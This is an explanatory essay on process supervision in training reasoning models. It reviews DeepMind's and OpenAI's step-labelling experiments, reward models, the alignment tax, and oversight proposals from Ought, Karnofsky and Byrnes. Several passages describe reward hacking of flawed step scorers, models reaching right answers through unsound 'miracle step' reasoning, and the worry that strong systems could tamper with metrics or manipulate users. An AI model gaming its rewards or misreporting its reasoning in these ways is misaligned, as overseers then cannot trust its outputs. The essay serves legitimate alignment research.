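# Process supervision and its adoption in training reasoning models

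## What step-by-step feedback is and how reasoning models are trained

Process supervision trains a language model with feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision, the usual alternative, gives feedback only on the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two at DeepMind, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and far more labels. Both groups used math problems, whose answers are easy to check. They also cared about the steps for a safety reason, because people can read a line of reasoning and object to it but can't do this with an answer alone.

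### Chains of thought and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. It may be two lines long for a simple sum, but it can run to thousands of tokens in current reasoning models. Judging the steps requires deciding where each one begins and ends, and the common but crude solution is to treat each line as a step. Lightman and colleagues gave their model a short round of extra training just to make it write each step on its own line.

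Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then adjust it to be useful. Reinforcement learning is one way to make that adjustment. The model writes several answers to a problem, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. These steps then repeat. The score often comes from a reward model, a second language model with an output layer that produces a number instead of text. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher number.

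Some tasks need no learned judge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, gives the example of a model asked to add up the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the correct answer, 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For computer code, the check is a set of tests that the program must pass, and for formal mathematics it can be a proof checker. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully with this method, and the rest of the industry soon made it a priority.

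*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many developers therefore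 keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

The weight applies to the whole answer, so every token in a correct solution gets the same +1.73, including tokens in mistaken or irrelevant steps. Training also penalizes a sound opening to a failed solution along with the rest. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and step feedback is an attempt to solve it.

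### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to predict whether a solution reaches the correct final answer. Each solution's label normally comes from checking its final answer against the answer key, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution, and its labels are judgements of the steps.

PRMs differ from ORMs in where their labels come from. The names are a little misleading, because an ORM can also score every step. In the version that Uesato and colleagues built, both models output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, but the researchers labelled every step for the ORM with the verdict on the final answer. The two training objectives are much the same. For each prediction p, the loss is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0, so a score of 0.40 for a step labelled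 correct gives a loss of about 0.92, and a score of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05.

Steps can be labelled in more than one way. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so each label indicates whether the reasoning is sound up to that point. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. For most of their data, annotators stopped at the first negative step.

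Human step labels are expensive because a person has to read and understand every line, whereas an answer key, once it exists, can grade any number of solutions for almost nothing. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) still lists this cost among the main obstacles to training good PRMs. The common substitute is the rollout label, an automatic step label set by how often sampled continuations from that step reach the correct answer.

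### Choosing an answer and supplying the reward

A finished PRM can do two quite different jobs, and much confusion about the evidence comes from running them together.

One use of a reward model is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to the same problem, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This does not change the model that wrote the solutions. It requires generating N times as many solutions, plus scoring them. Lambert notes that companies use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their reward models this way, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and deliberately did not train the model that wrote them.

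The other job is to supply the reward during training. The step scores feed into the updates, which push the model towards whatever the scorer rates highly. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives high scores to confident algebra with a dropped sign. Under best-of-N selection, this flaw does harm only when one of the N samples contains such an error and is ranked first. Under training, thousands of updates can push the model towards writing that kind of algebra. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between checking the answer and scoring the steps. A reward from checking the answer is reliable if the checker is, but it is sparse. Step scores give information throughout the solution, but they come from a learned model that may be biased or exploitable.

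Rejection sampling is an intermediate practice in which developers use a reward model to pick the best answers, then train the original model to imitate them. This changes the original model's parameters, but the reward model acts only as a filter. A PRM's success at picking answers is weak evidence that it would be a good source of reward.

### A worked example

Take two solutions to one problem, each with four steps, and suppose that a PRM has scored them as follows.

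| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Solution B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Ranking whole solutions requires a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues use the product of the step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. For A that is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90, or about 0.34. For B it is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so best-of-N selection keeps B. A plain average would penalize A's one doubtful step much less, giving A 0.81 and B 0.95.

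The product is biased against long solutions. A careful solution with twenty-one steps at 0.95 each scores 0.34, the same as A. Taking the minimum avoids this. But when Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps first as good and then as bad, the four versions differed by less than one percentage point in problems solved.

Now suppose the problem asks for |x|, the size of x without its sign. The correct value is x = 5, but the third step of solution A gets x = −5. The fourth step drops the sign and gets 5, which is the right final answer.

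An ORM would give each solution a single score, its estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct (Lightman and colleagues take this score from the last token). If both solutions appeared in its training data, both would be labeled 1, and an ORM that had learned its task perfectly would score A as highly as B. A real ORM might score A somewhat lower, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers and the model can learn that pattern, but A's label does not train it to do so. A verifiable reward would be 1 for both solutions.

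The error with |x| comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the ways a small model trained only on final answers got right results from bad reasoning. The most frequent was skipping a precondition, for instance dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Some were coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In what the paper calls miracle steps, the derivation does not lead to the correct value, but the model states it anyway. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 likeliest guesses for 83 percent of the miracle-step problems, against 63 percent for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers in its early training.

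The problem persisted in larger models. On 32 questions, the group found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the group picked questions on which every correct answer from the small model had rested on bad reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues had already measured this kind of failure as trace error, which is, among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contain at least one wrong step. Solution A would count towards it. They reported it separately for safety reasons, because anyone with an answer key can throw out wrong answers but can't use the key to detect bad reasoning behind a right one.

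### The alignment tax

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance that a developer gives up by using a safer method. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calculates the tax as the model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. If the score falls from 70 to 66, the tax is 4. If it rises from 70 to 74, the tax is −4, which means that the safer method performs better. For process supervision, the natural baseline is a comparable model trained with outcome supervision, so the tax is the outcome-supervised model's score minus the process-supervised model's score.

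Positive alignment taxes are fairly common. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made reasoning models less harmful but also less accurate on reasoning tests. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of Lightman's co-authors, separates this performance tax from the effort and expense of developing a safe model and from the delay before release. Process supervision could have a negative performance tax but a large development tax if people have to label hundreds of thousands of steps.

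Developers in a competitive market have a reason to leave out safety methods that make their models worse, but they may adopt methods that improve their models even if they don't care about safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) therefore advises designers of safety techniques to make them easy to implement and to keep any loss of capability small.

That ease of adoption also makes the history of process supervision hard to interpret, because developers can adopt a method that improves performance without wanting the oversight it was supposed to bring. The question is how far developers adopted step feedback for its effect on capability, and whether its adoption also let people see and approve the reasoning. Researchers describe what they wanted from the method in their papers. Controlled experiments can isolate its effects, whether the labels come from people or machines and whether the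 scorer is used to pick answers or provide the reward. Theory gives some idea of when step feedback should help. Developers' disclosures are almost the only evidence of its actual use in leading models, and Lambert warns that developers may have used techniques that their reports do not mention.

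## What researchers said process supervision was for

The argument for supervising process came from people worried about AI safety, but it included a claim about capability from the beginning. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the argument in April 2022 in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, an essay for Ought, a research organization building an AI research assistant, Elicit. They wrote that the essay contained almost no new ideas, and that most of the credit for any it did contain belonged to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, the first author of DeepMind's comparison later that year.

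### Ought's argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun placed AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers of an outcome-based system judge it by its final results and adjust every part to improve them, so a part may end up doing something nobody can describe. In a process-based system, people divide the task into pieces they understand and supervise each piece directly. For example, an outcome-based system that answers questions from the web could be a single network that learns to turn questions into answers. A process-based version would have separate networks for writing search queries, extracting relevant passages and summarizing them, each trained on human demonstrations of its job. A system would fall somewhere in between if it kept the separate parts but its query writer learned whichever queries led to highly rated answers.

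People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, without needing to see similar telescopes succeed first. Ought wanted AI to review scientific literature in a way people could trust for the same reason. If someone asked whether iron supplements would help them, the system would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one was a randomized trial on similar people with a low risk of bias, discard those that failed and summarize the rest. A person could check each step without already knowing the answer.

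The essay's short-term claim is that process-based systems have better "differential capabilities", meaning what AI is good at relative to other things it could be good at. Training on outcomes works best for tasks whose results are quick and easy to collect, such as keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in a short conversation. It works badly for predicting a vaccine's effects over decades, for policy, or for research on AI alignment, because the results are hard or impossible to collect. If people could break these long tasks into short steps that they know how to judge, AI could help with them too. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted this help because they expected AI to advance fast and thought society would need better forecasting and planning to cope.

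Ought's long-term concern was that AI systems could game the measures used to train them. No one can write down everything people want from an AI system, so developers use a substitute, such as a rating, that goes up when things seem good. A weak system can raise the rating only by doing better work, but a much stronger one might find it easier to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce the rating, and training would reward it for doing so. Ought proposed building the system from components whose roles people understand, instead of optimizing for the final measure. This approach, which the essay calls "safety by construction", depends on keeping the amount of unreadable computation small, which is a much stronger condition than asking a model to show its working.

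Stuhlmüller and Byun expected the two claims to merge as AI improved. They argued that people who knew only how to train on outcomes would have to leave AI out of most important tasks or hand those tasks to systems that pursued flawed objectives. Asked whether Ought worked on capabilities or alignment, they replied that its work on process-based systems tied the two together. Their position makes it hard to describe process supervision as a pure safety method that developers later adopted to improve capability.

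But the capability Ought had in mind was doing tasks with no answer key. The experiments that followed used maths problems with answer keys, where outcome supervision is easiest and most reliable. Higher maths scores are a real gain, but they do little for tasks such as vaccine forecasting unless the method transfers.

The essay also predicted that once engineers tracked an overall metric, they could nearly always improve it by training the whole system on it, and that the parts would gradually lose their separate meanings. Stuhlmüller and Byun noted that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. They hoped that impressive results from process feedback would change researchers' tastes. They also imagined an advanced process-based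 system in which one component could reject any change that blurred the role of another.

A commenter on the essay asked why the people maintaining such a system would install that safeguard despite strong pressure to optimize for the outcome. This objection is strong. The commenter also thought modular systems might still win, because one general vision network can serve many kinds of robot and so spread its training cost. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that their mechanism was much narrower than the pressure to optimize for outcomes, and they did not explain why a company would pay for it.

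### The aims at DeepMind and OpenAI

Uesato and colleagues took the distinction between process and outcome supervision from Ought's essay and from informal discussion, and as far as they knew, theirs was the first empirical paper to address it. They wanted steps that people can understand, most immediately for education, where an answer without a clear explanation may confuse a student. Their longer-term reason was AI safety, because understandable steps might help people detect a system that got good-looking results by deceptive or unethical means, such as subtly manipulating people to raise a metric.

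The researchers described some of the motivations for process feedback, including its effect on the incentive to tamper with rewards, as "yet to be empirically validated", and wrote that their dataset was too limited for studying certain safety problems. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, because it was a competitive benchmark and came with written reasoning. They expected maths to understate the difference between training on reasoning steps and training on final answers. A wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on answers also discourages bad reasoning. Manipulating users, by contrast, can raise their reported satisfaction, and training on satisfaction would then encourage manipulation.

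They generally advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. They acknowledged that supervising a process can require more expertise than measuring its outcome. A developer can train a system to design chip layouts by measuring power consumption and area, but supervising the design process would require people with detailed knowledge of layouts. For process-based methods to compete with outcome-based ones in general, people would need to understand much more than they do now, perhaps with the help of AI. The group also cared about performance, and the paper's abstract ends by reporting improvements on the best previous error rates.

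OpenAI presented the performance gains from process supervision before its benefits for alignment. Its announcement of 31 May 2023, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, opens with a new record in mathematical problem solving. It then describes "an important alignment benefit", which is that process supervision directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. In the accompanying paper, Lightman and colleagues follow the same order. They favour process supervision first because it shows exactly where an error occurred, and then because it is easier for people to interpret and rewards reasoning that they approve of. They close with the hope that their published labels will stimulate research on alignment. They also expected the method's negative alignment tax to encourage adoption.

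The experiment did not test the stated alignment benefit. OpenAI announced that it had trained a model by rewarding each correct step, but Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and they called reinforcement learning a natural next step. Their results showed that step labels produce a better reward model for evaluating maths solutions. It was still a prediction that a model trained on that reward model's scores would reason in ways that people endorse.

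Still, the paper's safety argument clearly draws on earlier work. Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's essay when they call process supervision "inherently safer", and they thank Uesato and his DeepMind coauthor Francis Song for feedback. Ought had also thanked Uesato. These links make it unlikely that OpenAI's researchers invented a safety rationale after seeing good results, but they don't show how much that rationale mattered to them.

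### Approving actions and scoring reasoning

Safety researchers used the word "process" for different things, which is part of why these aims are hard to judge. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cited Ought's essay when he wrote about process-based supervision, but his proposal worked differently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, misread the proposal at first and needed a long exchange of comments with Karnofsky to understand it. Byrnes then explained it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023).

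In Karnofsky's version, an AI system thinks for a limited time without access to the internet or people, then proposes an action, such as sending an email. For a small share of these proposals, an overseer halts the system and judges how reasonable the action looks before anyone carries it out. This judgement is the only training signal, and it applies only to the thinking the system did since its previous action. Training never rewards the system for what the email achieves, so a manipulative email earns no extra reward if it works. This approach is now also called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

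Supervision can be process-based in Karnofsky's sense even if the system's thinking is completely unreadable. In one of Byrnes's examples, the system brainstorms for five hours, with no person able to see any of it, and then proposes an email. This counts as long as the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours. Byrnes believed that Ought's version relied instead on limiting the complexity of the hidden computation between readable steps.

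OpenAI's method fits neither version. A PRM scores lines of reasoning, so it could not score the five hours of unreadable thought. It also does not limit the computation behind each line, because one large network writes every line. And a developer could add step scores to a system that is also rewarded when its email succeeds, which would bring back the incentive Karnofsky wanted to remove.

Uesato and colleagues explain in a footnote why the word "process" can cover both approving a model's actions and scoring its reasoning. The contrast between process and outcome applies to any sequence of actions, since a supervisor can judge each action on its own or judge all of them by their result. In a maths word problem the only actions are reasoning steps, so approving the actions and scoring the reasoning amount to the same thing. The two differ once a model can send emails or run code. An argument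 that approving actions in advance is safe then gives little support to scoring a chain of thought, and evidence that step scores improve maths has little bearing on approving actions.

Byrnes had a more basic objection to the original case for process supervision. People see a list of sensible steps and conclude that they know what the system is doing, but each step is the outcome of a process they can't see. Byrnes wrote that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game". Uesato and colleagues had similarly warned that a language model's written reasoning may not represent its internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations of the network. OpenAI's announcement did not repeat the warning, and a reader could easily take "a chain of thought that people endorse" to mean that people had endorsed the model's thinking rather than only the text it wrote.

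### The search for better mathematics

Step scoring also developed from earlier work that made no safety argument. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, introduced the GSM8K dataset because language models were still bad at arithmetic word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve. Fixing this by making the models bigger looked impractical. By a rough extrapolation from the paper's results, an 80 percent success rate would take a model with 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model used.

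"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" proposed a verifier, which later papers would call an outcome reward model (ORM). Using it to choose the best of 100 solutions to each problem raised performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The researchers knew that some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and they treated these as errors in the labels.

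Cobbe and colleagues were already scoring partial solutions. One version of their verifier scored only the whole solution, while another gave a score after every token, each still a prediction of the final result. The second version learned more slowly but eventually performed better. They suspected that predicting throughout the solution encouraged the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers. OpenAI researchers therefore had a performance reason to score partial solutions before Ought published its essay. They mention interpretability only in passing, when they remark that people can read solutions in ordinary language more easily than bare equations.

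Both later comparisons built on this work. Uesato and colleagues took their outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) from it, and Lightman and colleagues trained theirs in nearly the same way. Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and John Schulman co-wrote both OpenAI papers. From their perspective, human step labels look like the next improvement to a verifier.

Hunter Lightman described the project in much the same way in a July 2023 talk to OpenAI's online community, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (Lightman, 2023). He said the MathGen team was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. Its core questions included whether such models could do more than match patterns and whether they might one day solve problems that no person had solved. The project began from the observations that models did better when they reasoned step by step and that human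 feedback was a powerful way to shape their behaviour, so the team wondered what would happen if people gave feedback on every step. Near the end of the talk, Lightman mentioned alignment as a possible implication of the results.

An attendee then asked about proofs, which have no final answer to check. Lightman replied that the method was attractive partly because a person can check each step of a proof without an answer key. His reply is close to Ought's short-term claim, although the aim here was harder mathematics. He also said that the method was limited by the expertise it required. The team had recruited maths and physics PhD students to label the steps, and problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad would need people with even more expertise.

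Later interviews agree with the talk. Lightman recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, after the release of o1, that he had spent most of about two and a half years at OpenAI on getting models to solve maths problems better. Another researcher, Alex Wei, told Scientific American about the MathGen team's "mad dash" to prepare a model for the Olympiad. The 2023 talk is better evidence because Lightman gave it more than a year before o1 came out, and people looking back on a success tend to make the path to it seem more direct than it was.

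None of this shows that OpenAI's safety rationale was insincere. A paper with ten authors can have several motives, and one author, Jan Leike, worked on alignment. The documents show that the authors knew the safety argument and were willing to defend it in public, but not how much it mattered in decisions about money and staff, or whether OpenAI would have paid for 800,000 labels had the maths gains looked doubtful. We would know more if the authors had been forced to choose between safety and performance, but process supervision also gave better results in their tests.

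### Later papers on step scoring

The safety rationale is hard to find in later work. Of five hand-picked papers from 2024 to 2026, none gives safety or human oversight as a reason for step scoring in the passages that introduce it or explain its purpose.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in the Google paper *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, motivate their work by the difficulty language models have with maths and coding and by the high cost of step labels. They mention alignment with human preferences only as background. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applies PRMs to medical notes written by a language model, to select the most accurate note and the one physicians prefer. Its PRM gave very low scores to invented symptoms and treatments, which could protect patients. This paper therefore comes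 closest to a safety purpose, but it is more about the quality of the notes than oversight of the model.

The other three papers describe the purpose of step scoring while reviewing earlier research. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), process supervision is meant to evaluate and improve language models' reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026), which extends step scoring to models that look up documents as they reason, credits Lightman and colleagues with showing that step scoring improves mathematical reasoning. *VeriGate* presents step scoring as a remedy for sparse rewards. Its warning that PRMs can be exploited is about using them as the main reward, not about human oversight.

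A count of zero out of five can't support an estimate for the whole field. A literature review is also better evidence of how its authors understood a method than of why they worked on it, and researchers who care about oversight may not mention it in a paper about maths scores. Still, Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for process supervision, and only the one about performance appears in these later accounts.

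Luo and colleagues at Google changed both the method and its purpose. They advertise that their system labels steps without human intervention. It uses rollout labels, which count a partial solution as correct so far if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, so the labels come entirely from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues had anticipated this in 2022, when they noted that a judge of intermediate steps might evaluate the steps themselves or defer to their results. By Ought's definition, what Luo and colleagues called process supervision was much closer to the outcome end of the spectrum.

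## Experiments with human judgements of each step

In studies at DeepMind and OpenAI, people read model-written maths solutions line by line and marked the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found almost no difference in accuracy between process and outcome supervision, while Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clear advantage for process supervision. Only the DeepMind group measured whether the reasoning behind right answers was sound, and that measurement matters more to the safety case than either accuracy result.

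### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter language model and the GSM8K word problems, using 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. For outcome supervision, they gave it only the final answers, plus five worked examples in its prompt. This is the paper's best-known comparison, but nobody judged individual steps in it.

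The outcome-supervised model improved through expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones with the right answer. They ran five rounds and kept the best version.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. The imitation model got 22.3 percent of the problems wrong and the outcome-supervised model 23.5 percent. The difference, about 16 problems in 1,319, could easily be due to chance. Outcome supervision also required much less data, since a final answer takes one to four tokens and a written solution takes hundreds, so anyone who needed only right answers had little reason to collect written solutions.

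The models' reasoning differed more than their final answers. Annotators read each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly, with two people judging each solution. Trace error was 11.4 percent for the imitation model and 19.8 percent for the outcome-supervised model.

These figures are averages over annotators who often disagreed. If a solution counts as flawed only when both annotators found a mistake, the rates fall to 4.8 and 7.9 percent, or about 10 and 16 solutions, and chance could explain the gap. If one annotator finding a mistake is enough, the rates rise to 18.0 and 31.7 percent, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The outcome-supervised model did worse either way. Across the models, annotators gave the same verdict on 87 percent of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that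 corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.915 when annotators looked for the first mistake in the training data, which included many solutions with wrong answers, where errors are much easier to find.

Some of the errors were only bad wording. One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-supervised model correctly calculated six masks a day, wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled six to get the right answer, 12. Other errors were worse. In a problem about a classroom with 30 boys, the model repeatedly wrote that there were 3 boys but used 30 in the calculation and got the right total. An annotator had also rejected one solution because of a blank line, though the researchers thought it was correct.

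### The outcome model that learned to check steps

The DeepMind group used human step labels only when building reward models. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. The annotators could see a correct worked solution as they looked for the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The group collected labels only for problems on which the imitation model's most common answer was wrong, to make the most of a small budget.

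The dataset contained 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because it was so small, the researchers started the PRM from the ORM's parameters instead of training it separately. The PRM was therefore an ORM with some further training on human labels, which made a large difference between the two less likely.

They used the reward models to choose among the 96 solutions at test time. For each final answer, they added up the scores of the solutions that reached it. They then took the answer with the highest total and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it. Three solutions that end in 12 and score 0.5 each would beat a single solution that ends in 14 and scores 0.9.

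The table shows the main results. In the range after each trace error, the lower figure counts only mistakes that both annotators found, and the upper figure counts mistakes that at least one found.

| How the model was trained | How its answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
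| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Uesato and colleagues trained the ORM only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time and labels of the kind it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Part of this gap is unavoidable. If a solution goes wrong at step five, the ORM's label for step one is "incorrect", even though nothing in step one reveals the later mistake. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared on the last step alone. At that point the two kinds of label differ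 only for solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the ORM's predictions tended to match the human labels, which marked these solutions wrong. The researchers suspected that recognizing a sound step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer.

An ORM that checks steps can also be used to train a model to write better ones. In training with ORM scores, the model wrote 96 complete solutions to each problem and learned from the one that the ORM rated highest. With PRM scores, it wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the best and continued from there. Both methods led to about the same trace error, 3.4 percent with the ORM and 3.8 percent with the PRM. Even a model that had seen no human-written solutions beyond the five in its prompt reached 5.5 percent with ORM scores, but it stayed at 12.4 percent when it learned from every solution with a right answer.

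Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. But the human step labels added very little. Most of the improvement came from imitating good solutions and using either kind of reward model. When a model that had started by imitating people was trained further on final answers, its trace error rose from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

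When the imitation model declined the 30 percent of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1 to 2.7 percent, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was only about threefold for the model trained on right answers. The researchers thought that a reward model's confidence might be more accurate when the steps were reliable, but they did not test this. The type of supervision made no noticeable difference on harder pre-algebra problems, where every model got 60 to 70 percent wrong.

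The group warned that the ORM's success might depend on the close link in maths between sound steps and right answers. That link may be weaker in current reasoning models. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps feed into the final answer and reports that wrong steps seldom affect it in some of these models, mostly because the model backtracks, checks its work or drops an assumption. Trace error does not distinguish these cases from right answers reached by luck. The annotation rules in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) have the same problem. Annotators judge the answer and the reasoning separately, and they mark the earliest false statement even if the model later corrects it. A long chain of thought with a corrected mistake would then get the same verdict as one that reached the answer by accident.

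### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues released their study in May 2023. They used a harder dataset, MATH, and a stronger model, the base version of GPT-4 before any training on human preferences. A single version of that model wrote all the solutions.

OpenAI's dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers collected more than a million labels but excluded those used for quality control and those from unfinished tasks. Annotators knew the correct final answer but, unlike DeepMind's annotators, did not see a worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. Each annotator first labelled 30 test solutions and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of them. The researchers also inserted test solutions at random during the work and removed annotators whose quality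 fell too far.

Lightman and colleagues first asked annotators to rate several possible next steps at each point in a solution, with the option of writing their own if all of them were bad. This went badly because annotators spent much of their time on repetitive alternatives, or on solutions whose steps were reasonable but made no progress. After about 40,000 labels, the researchers switched to showing annotators complete solutions and having them stop at the first bad step.

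They also stopped choosing solutions at random. A reward model learns little from obviously wrong solutions, so they looked for ones that their current PRM rated highly but that had the wrong final answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM after each one. Only 13 percent of the solutions from these rounds had the correct final answer, although 74 percent of the labelled steps were correct. Selecting solutions this way was sensible for improving the PRM's accuracy, but annotators seldom read solutions with right answers and bad reasoning, whose errors can't be found by checking the final answer.

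For the main test, the model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, the ORM for 72.4 percent, and majority voting for 69.6 percent. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions, partly because a larger pool contains more bad solutions that look convincing. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the PRM held steady. In one cherry-picked example, the PRM found a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that the model solved only 0.1 percent of the time. It also missed some simple mistakes, such as combining terms on one side of an equation and leaving the other side untouched.

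This comparison was not controlled. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM, but Lightman and colleagues had chosen the PRM's solutions for being deceptive. Adding those solutions to the ORM's training data did not help.

To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power. More human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the same solutions in two ways, once by marking the steps up to the first error and once by marking only whether the solution contained an error. An answer key provided a third set of labels. They trained a small reward model on each set and used it to choose among 500 solutions.

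Step labels worked better than whole-solution labels at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than those from the answer key, because they did not reward bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Step labels therefore seem to help both by catching bad reasoning that an answer key misses and by showing where it went wrong. Lightman and colleagues thought that locating the error mattered because most solutions to a hard problem contain one, and an ORM has to infer its location from a single label for the whole solution.

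The smaller experiment is the paper's best evidence that step labels themselves improve a reward model. However, it relies on automated judgements of which steps are correct. It also matches the number of solutions but not the cost of labelling them, since grading with an answer key is nearly free.

The paper used the same simulation to estimate that choosing deceptive solutions makes labelling 2.6 times more data-efficient. The researchers gave each small PRM a training set in which 80 percent of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and the other 20 percent were the most convincing of the remainder. They then compared how fast performance rose with the amount of data. Nobody measured the gain on human labels. When the researchers tried to retrain the small selecting model between rounds, as they had in the real data collection, the process became unstable and gave no improvement.

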